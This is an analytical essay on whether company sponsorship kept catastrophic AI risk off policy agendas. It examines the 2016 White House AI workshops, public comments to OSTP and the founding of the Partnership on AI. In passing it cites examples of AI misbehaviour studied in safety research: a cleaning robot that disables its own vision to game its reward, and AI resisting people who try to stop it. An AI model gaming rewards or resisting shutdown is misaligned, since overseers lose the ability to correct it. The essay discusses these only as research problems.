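# Industry Sponsorship and the AI Risks on International Policy Agendas, 2016–2026

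## What the question is and what would answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of international policy in the second half of the 2010s. Governments, international organisations, universities and companies began to hold conferences, workshops and summits on it, and to appoint expert groups that wrote reports and principles. Companies that develop AI paid for many of these meetings, co-hosted them, or supplied people to organise them and draft the results.

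Participants had many problems to choose from. Present-day harms come from AI already in use and include discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of society, including human extinction. Much of the concern about catastrophe centres on loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Writers on the subject usually connect loss of control with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, or with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Deliberate misuse could also cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, so a policy text can address catastrophic risk without covering loss of control.

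By 2016 this was a familiar debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller in 2014, and thousands of people, including many AI researchers, had signed a 2015 open letter on keeping AI safe and beneficial. But the reports and principles from international meetings over the following years rarely mentioned catastrophic risk. In November 2023, the British government put it first on the programme for a summit of governments at Bletchley Park.

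Companies supported many of the earlier meetings, which suggests that sponsorship caused the gap, but it may not have. No published study appears to have coded the agendas and speakers of AI policy meetings by funder across the whole period. The available evidence consists of case histories, draft texts and counts of topics in published documents.

### What a convening does, and how companies support one

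A convening is a conference, workshop, summit or expert group that brings people together to discuss or draft policy. Few convenings make law, and they mostly affect what governments do next. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the AI summits as building momentum on an international agenda, although the conversations at them are too shallow for substantive scientific work. A convening can also lead to further work. Governments used the 2023 summit to commission an international scientific report on advanced AI, which 96 experts then wrote. The report, declaration or set of principles that a meeting produces gives the next group of drafters a list of problems to start from, and somebody has to add any risk that the list omits.

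Organisers decide which risks go on a summit's agenda long before it opens. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the officials who plan these summits, treats scope, hosting arrangements and the selection of participants as separate design choices. A sponsor can influence any of these choices.

Company support, or co-sponsorship, takes several forms. The simplest is cash, where a company pays for a venue, a session or travel and usually gets its name on the programme. A company may instead co-host, which makes it one of the organisers, or lend staff to chair sessions or sit on the programme committee. Its employees may also hold seats in the group that drafts the output, which can require nothing from the company beyond their time.

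Industry representatives' seats on expert groups can matter more than industry funding. Interviewees in *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) described European Union expert groups in which industry representatives helped draft the agendas of key events and were overrepresented in the vote on the year's priorities. In one group, company representatives listened at a meeting but would not answer questions. The paper warns against excluding industry entirely, since companies have useful knowledge, and recommends inviting them as outside experts when needed.

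Companies can also fund events indirectly. The best-documented case concerns soft drinks. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* (Gunnarsson, Ruskin and colleagues, 2023) used documents from 22 freedom-of-information responses to identify 239 health-related events between 2009 and 2018. Coca-Cola had funded 158 of them. It paid the organisers directly in 28 cases, paid speakers in 60, and funded the other 70 through third parties that it financed. An event with no corporate logo may therefore still depend on corporate money. Calling a convening "independent", meaning that it has no company money or company organisers, is accurate only to a degree, and each case needs checking.

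### From sponsorship to agenda

A sponsor can shape a meeting most directly by choosing a theme. Coca-Cola received two panels for a $100,000 donation to a 2012 congress on physical activity and public health. The company's chief health and science officer, Rhona Applebaum, wrote to researchers that it had "no part in designing" them "other than suggesting a topic area". That was enough to put sedentary behaviour on the programme of a meeting where people might otherwise have talked about sugar.

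Gunnarsson and colleagues found that a $30,000 payment to another congress in 2015 let the company choose a keynote speaker. A sponsor can use this kind of influence without asking anyone to say something they do not believe. It can find someone who already holds a view that suits it and give that person a larger audience, and the speaker may feel entirely free.

Once a meeting has to produce a text, influence shifts to the people drafting it. Whoever writes the first version decides which risks get their own heading. Other members can soften a sentence, ask for evidence that does not yet exist, or propose leaving a subject for later. Where the group works by consensus, any member can also in effect veto a passage by holding it up until the others give way. A sponsor outside the drafting group can try for a similar effect by threatening to withdraw.

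The last route needs no action from the sponsor. Organisers of a conference in Brazil cancelled a debate on childhood obesity because they feared it would deter sponsors. Such self-censorship leaves very little evidence, since the sponsor makes no request and the audience doesn't find out what was dropped.

None of these routes is open everywhere. *A Good Practice Guide for Organizing the Scientific Program of International Conferences* tells organisers to plan the scientific programme fully independently of business interests and to give companies satellite sessions instead. Some organisers manage this. Family doctors interviewed for *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* recalled drug companies trying to set the agenda at "less mature" education groups, but most said their own groups prevented it, and one claimed "complete control over content and speaker".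 A sponsor's name on a programme shows that there was an opportunity for influence, but not whether anyone used it.

### Power over what nobody raises

Political scientists have a well-known account of how power can keep subjects from coming up. In the early 1960s, sociologists kept finding that a small elite ran American communities, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that both camps had overlooked a "second face" of power. The article criticised Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?*, a leading pluralist study, and offered the second face as a wider view of how politics works (Stone, 2006).

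A sequel, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), defined nondecision-making as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues" through a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. One example came from a study of a small town where school administrators had real grievances. They knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept their grievances to themselves and the town never had to reject them.

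In the 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz also argue that power requires a conflict over values or courses of action, compliance, and the complying person's fear of losing something they value more than what they would gain by refusing. In their example, a sentry shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" at a man in uniform, who stops. If he stopped because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference, and they deny that the sentry exercised power over him. Similarly, if an organiser leaves human extinction out of a programme because it seems far-fetched, the sponsor's money did not cause the omission, even if the sponsor is pleased and pays half the bill.

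Bachrach and Baratz add a complication, the "rule of anticipated reactions", which they take from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, every bill will pass, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, an organiser who proposes only sessions that sponsors will like may go for years without hearing an objection, and the record will look like complete freedom. People can also guess wrongly and conform to a wish that the other side never had. Organisers might have dropped catastrophic risk to please companies that did not mind the subject, in which case sponsorship would have caused the omission even though no sponsor wanted it.

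This kind of power is a current concern in AI policy. In early 2024, for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems people discuss at all, came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel of industry influence. One expert described companies hosting workshops or presentations for policymakers that frame certain harms as the salient ones. Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was in a state of regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under that definition, a company can do much to shape an agenda without causing regulatory capture. The interviews also show only what informed people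 believed was happening, and they took place after catastrophic risk had already reached the top of the agenda.

### Evidence from medicine, food and tobacco

Research on other industries gives some idea of how often sponsors get what they want. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes the broadest summary, a scoping review (a survey of the existing studies on a question) by Alice Fabbri and colleagues. They searched three databases for empirical studies from any field on how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions, and kept 36 articles.

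Nineteen of the 36 studies compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies can sell. Seven analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These seven are the most relevant to meetings, because the strategies they revealed included spreading an industry's research agenda through "conferences, committees and other joint initiatives". The other ten used surveys and interviews. Researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could sway their priorities, but they disagreed about the proper role of industry, and their opinions tended to vary with whether they accepted industry money.

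Food research illustrates the pattern. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* discusses a set of industry-sponsored projects, of which 40% dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Both subjects are legitimate, but this balance suits companies that sell processed food.

But *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several authors who found that commercial ties had not significantly skewed academic agendas. It also points to a weakness in the surveys and interviews on which much of this work relies: researchers may not notice an outside influence on what they study. That weakness applies equally to research on AI policy, where much of the testimony comes from people who attended the meetings.

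For meetings, the closest thing to a proper comparison comes from research on tobacco. Among articles on second-hand smoke, 22% of those from sponsored symposia assessed its health effects, compared with 49% of those in ordinary journals. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 35% of the symposium articles and 6% of the journal articles. The sponsored meetings gave less attention to the most important harm, and the choice of speakers probably accounts for part of the difference.

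The Coca-Cola research is more detailed but has a weaker design. Of the 158 funded events, 34 were about physical activity, 21 about nutrition and one about a tax on soft drinks, but Gunnarsson and colleagues do not compare these figures with the topics of the 81 events the company did not fund. They state that they did not observe whether attempts to influence conference agendas succeeded.

Comparisons of this kind are hard to make even in medicine. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* found that drug companies sponsored nearly all the cancer meetings it examined, leaving almost no unsponsored meetings for comparison. Disclosure does not help much either. At a large dental congress described in *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference*, the dental industry sponsored 30 of the 74 main lectures, but only six of 163 invited presenters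 declared a possible financial conflict of interest.

It is uncertain how far the evidence from other industries applies to AI. As in those industries, the awkward subject is harm from the sponsor's own product. But scientists had good evidence about smoking and sugary drinks when sponsors steered discussion elsewhere, whereas in 2016 AI researchers disagreed about whether catastrophic risk deserved attention at all. The sponsor's commercial interest is also less clear with AI. A cigarette company gains nothing from talk of lung cancer, but talk of catastrophe could hurt an AI company by leading to regulation or help it by making the technology sound powerful.

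### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first possible explanation is that sponsors, or organisers with sponsors in mind, kept catastrophic risk off the agenda by one or more of the routes above. The second is that the meetings reflected expert opinion at the time. If most of the researchers whom governments consulted thought the danger remote or speculative, an agenda based on their views would have left it out regardless of who sponsored the meeting. The third is that organisers followed their own priorities. People worried about superintelligence, people studying discrimination and surveillance, and officials seeking economic growth moved in largely separate circles, and each group invited its own members and put its own concerns first.

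These explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Company-backed and independent meetings of the same year | Drafts and correspondence | When the risk should reach the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company influence | Independent meetings raise the risk more often | Objections from company members, or organisers' worries about sponsors | When companies lose their role or change their position |
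| Expert opinion | Both kinds omit it | Doubts about the evidence, including from people without company ties | When prominent experts change their minds |
| Organisers' priorities | The split follows intellectual community, whoever pays | Little dispute, because the invitation list and scope exclude the subject from the start | When different people do the organising |

The comparison in the second column is the most useful but also the easiest to get wrong, because sponsors choose their events. In *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, Wang (2026) examined 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, recorded 19,124 sponsorships at 168 of them, and observes that companies typically sponsor conferences that already cover topics that interest them. The number of sponsors per conference rose greatly in machine learning after 2015 but did not grow significantly in the theory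 of computation. Sponsors were clearly not the reason that machine-learning conferences discussed machine learning. Similarly, a company might have supported a policy workshop because its organisers were already interested in jobs, fairness and innovation. In that case, the workshop would have ignored catastrophic risk even without the company's support.

Many of the independent meetings that discussed catastrophic risk depended on charitable donors who cared about it. A difference between their agendas and those of company-funded meetings could mean that companies suppressed the subject, that donors promoted it, or that each funder found organisers who agreed with it. Government meetings without company money are a better test, though a ministry that wants a thriving AI industry may itself avoid alarming subjects.

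The explanations can also be true together and hard to separate. The political theorist Steven Lukes extended the idea of hidden power to include shaping what other people believe their interests are. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies his approach to six United States Senate hearings on AI, looking for industry-dominated framings in the testimony of 21 witnesses. If company money had influenced which questions AI researchers took seriously, their sincere opinions would be partly a product of sponsorship. A finding that company-backed and independent meetings left a risk off their agendas equally often would then fit either explanation.

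### Why absence alone proves nothing

Any agenda leaves out most possible risks, and almost any omission will suit some company. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked risks of AI, and connects current safety priorities with corporate-led initiatives and technical research. The risks it calls neglected are quite different from those on a list that begins with extinction. Advocates for any missing subject can make the same argument, and the omission alone doesn't show whether a sponsor blocked the subject, the experts dismissed it or nobody thought of it.

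Counting instances of company influence does not answer the question either. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 cases of capture patterns in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU AI Act and three AI summits between 2023 and 2025. This is a substantial record of companies trying to shape policy. The most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But the count covers no events before 2023 and has no comparison group of meetings where companies were absent.

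Bachrach and Baratz faced a similar problem, since critics could say that a nondecision is a nonevent, which nobody can observe. Their reply was that a researcher can still observe the latent issue and the values and procedures that suppress it. For AI meetings, this means looking for people who tried to raise catastrophic risk and finding out what happened. The evidence could be a passage in an early draft that is missing from the final text, a refused session, or a public complaint from a member of the drafting group. A passage's removal is evidence of company influence if it followed a company representative's objection, but evidence against it if academics without company ties raised the same objection.

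Records that don't mention sponsors need the same caution. Before the 2012 congress on physical activity, Coca-Cola prepared a statement that it had no involvement in deliberations over the agenda, topics or speakers. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) compares the statement with the company's emails, in which Applebaum suggested topics to the researchers it sponsored. Two years later, the chairman of the next congress wrote that he and Applebaum had agreed on a session about a Coca-Cola-funded study "as part of our sponsorship agreement". Seven documents in the 36,931 pages obtained through public records requests referred to the company's sponsorship of the congress.

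## 2016: the White House workshops and their report

The US government's public workshops on AI in 2016 provide an early test of these explanations. On 3 May the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced the workshops and a new subcommittee of officials to follow the technology. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2016), the risks listed in the announcement included job losses and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI. OSTP planned four workshops but held five. It also asked the public for written comments, and the administration published a report in October.

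Companies had a limited formal role. The National Science and Technology Council's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from a subcommittee made up only of federal departments, agencies and White House offices, and no company co-hosted a workshop. But company employees could influence what officials heard, because they spoke at the workshops, co-chaired one of them and submitted comments.

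### Hosts and speakers

| Date and place | Subject | Hosts alongside OSTP |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May, Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June, Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June, Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
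| 28 June, Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July, New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

Some of these hosts may have used corporate donations, so the list does not prove that the workshops were free of company money.

The Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists mostly academics and officials as speakers at the first event, in Seattle, along with Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft. Ed Felten, the White House deputy chief technology officer and co-chair of the subcommittee, told the audience that the government was nowhere near regulating AI broadly. According to MIT Technology Review (2016), he added that the challenge was to keep AI "safe, controllable, and predictable as it gets smarter".

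Most of the other speakers focused on nearer-term issues. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni opened the workshop by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later, and that current efforts should go to issues such as jobs and privacy. When an audience member pressed him, Etzioni agreed that increasingly complex software would behave in unexpected ways. Conn (2016) reported in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* that his opening argument set the tone for the day. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The article does not object to the emphasis on the short term, although the institute might have been expected to, and it presents the near-term issues as ones that people would also have to solve before AGI.

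The Washington workshop covered urban computing, environmental sustainability, health and public welfare. Wright (2016), in *The Future of AI*, names two keynote speakers, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Lynn Overmann, a White House adviser who talked about criminal justice. Other speakers described software that tracks whales or plans patrols against poachers. A professional society and a consortium of computing researchers hosted the workshop and were responsible for its programme, which focused on useful applications and left little room for discussing catastrophic risks.

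### Pittsburgh and New York

Only the Pittsburgh workshop was about the control of AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), many technical leaders believed that a lack of confidence in the safety of AI systems was the main limit on using them. The announcement gives the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night, and doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. A company that hoped to sell self-driving cars had good reason to welcome a meeting that treated safety as a practical obstacle.

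Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists 19 speakers for the public workshop. Ten came from universities, five from government and four from companies: Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, Sarah Loos of Google, Drew Bagnell of Uber and Brian Murray of the car-parts maker ZF. The day before, the university held a smaller technical workshop, which its Science of Security Lablet co-sponsored. The nine speakers there included Horvitz, Dario Amodei of Google Brain and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute.

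The technical day mattered for the report, which drew on two men who appear in the recordings of that day but not of the public one. Amodei was the first author of a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which uses a cleaning robot to explain how AI can go wrong. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its own vision. The National Science and Technology Council quoted the paper's list of problems at length. It also relied on Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, who argued that the best protection against unintended outcomes was to list the bad ones and test for each.

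The New York event, AI Now, had a much narrower time frame. Crawford chaired it with Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) describes a focus on decisions people would have to make in the next five to ten years in the areas of social inequality, health, labour and ethics. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop and joined a free public programme in the evening. The organisers had sent them primers on the four areas beforehand.

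Two companies co-sponsored AI Now in a weak sense, since they employed Crawford and Whittaker, who ran it. The event's title already included the words "in the Near-Term" when the White House announced the series in May, so nobody needed to reject a session on extinction. AI Now is therefore a poor example of company staff keeping catastrophic risk off a programme. Crawford also asked who benefits from AI, who decides how it works and who faces the risks, which were hardly convenient questions for Microsoft.

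Microsoft and Google also had staff on the programme in Pittsburgh. If either company had a single position on long-term risk, it was not apparent across the two events. The difference between the events fits the organisers' own priorities better than company influence. Computer scientists and safety engineers ran one, and people interested in inequality and labour ran the other. This is only moderate evidence against company influence, because a private request from an employer would probably have left no record.

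### What the public wrote

Anyone could submit written comments, so these came from a wider group. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics. Safety and control came third, and the last topic was anything else that respondents thought officials should consider. Respondents had until 22 July, less than four weeks after publication, to submit up to 2,000 words.

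Felten and Lyons (2016), the officials who handled the comments, counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry, but did not give a figure for each group. There were fewer than 161 senders. In the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the published collection of responses, X (a research company owned by Google's parent Alphabet) and one student each appear twice with nearly the same text. Two people advised officials to watch *The Terminator*, and some entries are a single line.

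The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep highly capable AI safe, published excerpts from about 15 of the more substantial responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* selects passages about safety and long-term outcomes, so it cannot show how common each view was. But together with the full collection, it shows which kinds of sender held which views.

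| Sender | Type | View of superintelligence or loss of control | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Business association | Fears of rogue AI misunderstand the technology | No broad regulation |
| Facebook | Company | None stated | Light-touch regulation |
| X | Company | None stated, but supports research on unintended behaviour | No early, prescriptive rules |
| Manuel Beltran, Boeing | Company employee | AGI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" | Long-term work on the ethics of AGI |
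| Ian Goodfellow, OpenAI | Researcher at a laboratory that was then a non-profit | AI will eventually need to share its users' values | Public money for early research |
| AAAI | Professional society | Most AI researchers are sceptical | Urgent research on safety engineering |
| Future of Humanity Institute | University research centre under Bostrom | Long-term concerns need technical work now | Research on four specific problems |
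| MIRI | Non-profit institute | Advanced AI may pursue the wrong goals | Technical research, no broad regulation |

The Chamber argued that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming sentient and so reflect a misunderstanding of what AI is. Nate Soares of MIRI addressed this point in his own response, writing that researchers' worries had little to do with the "emergent consciousness" of Hollywood films. They were concerned that a system might pursue its programmed goals all too well when those goals did not match what people intended. The Chamber's argument did not address that concern.

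Two think tanks asked officials to avoid the subject of existential risk from AI. The Niskanen Center recommended that official discussion focus on actual or predictable risks and leave doomsday scenarios to novels and "high-school debate clubs". Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, urged policymakers not to give in to "alarmist narratives", including the idea of an existential threat. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton complained that "tech billionaires" and the media were creating hysteria about killer robots and drowning out more legitimate ethical concerns. These were open attempts to set the policy agenda, and at least one came from a company.

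But academics made similar complaints. AAAI, with more than 3,000 members, blamed popular media and prominent people from outside the field for the attention to superintelligence, and warned against curtailing research "because of false perceptions of threat". The artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. AAAI's response is hard to read as an industry message, because it complained that companies were drawing researchers away from universities and suggested that government consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. It also took loss of control seriously as an engineering problem, to be studied in AI as in any other autonomous system.

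Company staff were divided too. Beltran's warning about AGI was more alarming than anything in MIRI's excerpts, although he worried even more that brain emulation would let the richest and most powerful people multiply their influence. Google endorsed the research programme in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which some of its own researchers had helped to write. Facebook's response came closest to what a simple theory of company influence would predict. It described the company's products, cited a study Facebook had commissioned that estimated AI's economic impact over ten years at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion, and did not discuss long-term risk.

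### What the report did with extinction

In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI, until machines are far ahead of people. One possible result, it says, is that people would at best lose control over their future and at worst die out. The council adds in a footnote that such growth may not be likely or even possible. It then describes a more positive future, which it attributes to many researchers, where AI systems work as helpers and teammates.

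The council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It said that prudence called for some attention to the possibility, but that these concerns should not be the main driver of policy. It did recommend that officials watch for milestones, in the United States and abroad, that could mean AGI was approaching, and that industry keep the government informed about them. It also noted that competition could make company laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor.

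So the 2016 report did address catastrophic risk. Officials made a decision about it, in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, and they did so in public and gave reasons. Although some think tanks wanted the government to avoid such talk, those who wanted attention to AGI got a page of discussion and some monitoring.

The council's safety recommendations have a fairly clear origin. AAAI had called for a discipline of AI safety engineering, and speakers in Pittsburgh had repeatedly done the same. The council then recommended that AI and safety professionals work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. It was more open-minded about superintelligence than AAAI, which had called the threat a false perception.

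### Whose opinion was it?

One phrase in the report does suggest that officials deferred to industry. The council agreed with "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that AGI was at least decades away. If those experts worked at Google and Microsoft, companies supplied the main factual premise for giving the risk low priority.

The phrase probably has a broader meaning. Elsewhere in the report, the council refers to the "private-sector co-hosts" of the five workshops, and these co-hosts were all universities or associations. The council seems to have used "private-sector" to mean people outside the federal government. This reading fits the expert opinion explanation well, since academics such as Etzioni and the professional societies were telling officials the same thing.

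Even so, the council overstated the consensus. The footnote to that sentence gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, followed by examples of predictions that had proved too optimistic, but it cites no survey. Later in the report, the council cites a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. According to the covering letter, however, it is "very unlikely" that machines will match human intelligence broadly within 20 years, or by 2036. A respondent could hold both views only by placing most of that 50% in the four years between the two dates. The council reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but the same uncertainty applied to its own.

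President Obama took a similar position in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes. He said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off, that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, and that it would be prudent to look for benchmarks that showed it coming. He thought in terms of three or five decades, and mentioned that Elon Musk had spoken to him about superintelligence. The council also noted that "influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the fear. Business leaders therefore gave some of the best-known warnings in 2016, and much of the reassurance came from professors.

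Officials also heard from many people more than once. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which plans periodic studies of AI's effects on society, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016, and the council cited it several weeks later. The report's 17 authors included Etzioni and Ryan Calo, a law professor who had helped to organise the Seattle workshop. Two more, Greg Hager and David Parkes, gave opening remarks in Washington, according to the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good Speakers*.

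Hager and Parkes also helped write the account of that workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2019), with Milind Tambe, another member of the Stanford panel, and Terah Lyons, who had handled the public comments at OSTP. It describes the purpose of the workshop, and of the whole series, as encouraging public dialogue. When a workshop, a study panel and a government report draw on overlapping groups of experts, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general consensus than it looks. Some of the experts were also organisers, which makes it hard to separate expert opinion from the organisers' priorities.

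### Were the same policies right either way?

The council's main argument for giving the long-term risk little weight was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

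This argument is logically valid. If one set of policies is best whether or not the fears are justified, it has the highest expected value at any probability, so officials don't need to agree on how likely the fears are to be justified.

The word "almost" is a problem for the argument, because two policy packages can be nearly identical and still differ in the item that matters most. A research programme might be a waste of money if the fears were groundless, but prevent a loss a thousand times its cost if they were justified. It would then be worth funding if the chance that they were justified was above one in a thousand. The council's own list included research on managing long-term capabilities. The value of that research depends heavily on *p*, and the argument does not show how much to spend on it.

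The argument also depends on work on present risks carrying over to later ones, and there was some support for this in 2016. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an ethics adviser at the AI company Lucid, told Conn that making current machine-learning decisions transparent would also help people understand later systems. The Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics for long-term safety. Two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight (keeping a system on course when people can check it only occasionally), were also on the list that the council quoted from Amodei's paper.

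The institute's other two topics were not on that list. One was interruptibility, which means ensuring that an AI system has no incentive to resist people who try to stop it. This is close to the core of concerns about losing control of AI, and a government concerned only with privacy and car safety would have had less reason to fund it.

Testing may not work for more advanced AI either. Moore's method requires someone to think of each bad outcome in advance. The Future of Life Institute argued in its response that people cannot reliably do this, even with a lot of effort, because they take so much of what they value for granted. Andrew Critch of MIRI similarly argued that building something to see what happens was useful in current machine learning, but that nobody should develop superintelligent machines that way.

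Another recommendation was to increase funding for basic AI research. At the New York event, Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had said that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress would be good for growth, but if the fears about AI were justified, it could also leave less time to solve the control problem. The right policy, or at least the right balance between making AI more capable and making it safer, therefore depended on whether those fears were justified.

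Yet the people who took the fears most seriously wanted a broadly similar programme. Soares recommended against broad regulation because AI could do much good in the near future and experts were uncertain about what would come later. He wanted more technical research and, in the long term, incentives for developers in different countries and companies to cooperate instead of racing. After the report came out, MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI reasonable. MIRI would have had good reason to protest if companies had pushed its concern aside, so its approval is some evidence that they had not, though it may have been glad to see the White House discuss the subject at all.

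AI had already come up at the United Nations, the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the council's report recommended that the government draw up a list of AI topics for international engagement. The State Department had identified privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and the long-term effect of AI on employment as policy areas to watch abroad, but it had not included loss of control.

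## 2016–2017: a company partnership, a donor-funded conference and a UN summit

Between September 2016 and June 2017, three forums for discussing AI started with very different backers. Five technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, with money from private donors. The UN's telecommunication agency hosted the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. Expert opinion is unlikely to have changed much in nine months, so any large difference between the three agendas probably has another cause.

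### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. Parloff (2016) reported that the companies wanted the new non-profit to "advance public understanding" of AI. According to DeepMind (2016), they also aimed to work out best practices on some of the field's most difficult ethical issues.

The Partnership on AI had very strong company support. Its founders pledged an undisclosed sum for several years but promised that the organisation would be "fiercely independent", according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists dues from for-profit members and money from foundations as its sources of income.

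Apple joined the Partnership in January 2017, and the Partnership named a board of 12. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* lists six company employees and six outsiders. The outsiders included Amodei, who had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, and Furman, the former White House economist who had wanted more AI. The others came from AAAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley. Companies had no majority, but if the board decided by majority vote, their six members could block anything by voting together. A later board, shown in Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, had 13 members, including seven from companies, and Amodei was no longer on it.

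The first co-chairs were Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Horvitz told reporters that an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI's threats was one reason for starting the Partnership. Statt's *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* added that the companies also faced possible regulation that might slow them down. An organisation that wants to calm the public has a motive to avoid talking about human extinction. But Horvitz may have thought the fears were exaggerated, which is what AAAI had told the White House that summer.

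Horvitz knew the arguments, having co-chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI. In *AI People and Society* (2017), an editorial in *Science*, he wrote that fears of superintelligence and loss of control echo "themes from age-old stories", then turned to nearer-term issues. The tone is dismissive, but he did not avoid the subject, since "runaway AI" is among the concerns in the description of his talk in Data & Society's *AI in the Open World*, which also presented the Partnership.

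The founding texts nevertheless left out loss of control. Partnership on AI's *Tenets* are eight commitments on matters such as open research, sharing benefits widely and listening to the public. The closest they come to loss of control is a promise to ensure that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy and "operates within secure constraints". The members also promised to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, which might cover some weapons but would not obviously cover a system that its developers could no longer stop.

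The Partnership divided its work into six themes and put "Safety-Critical AI" first. Partnership on AI's *About Us* illustrates this theme with healthcare and transport, where AI might prevent "thousands of needless deaths". It also calls for systems "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect, and the Partnership's goals include best practices on "containment". Researchers worried about superintelligence used the same vocabulary, so they could reasonably have expected the Partnership to have a place for their work. But its answer to a question about the biggest risks of AI covers safety, trustworthiness, fairness, transparency and AI's influence on people, and does not mention catastrophe.

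### The safety theme in practice

The institutes most concerned with catastrophic risk welcomed the Partnership. Bostrom called it "encouraging that the industry is taking the initiative" in an endorsement on the Partnership's website. The Future of Life Institute also greeted it warmly in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016). Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the Partnership's leaders, was already on the institute's scientific advisory board.

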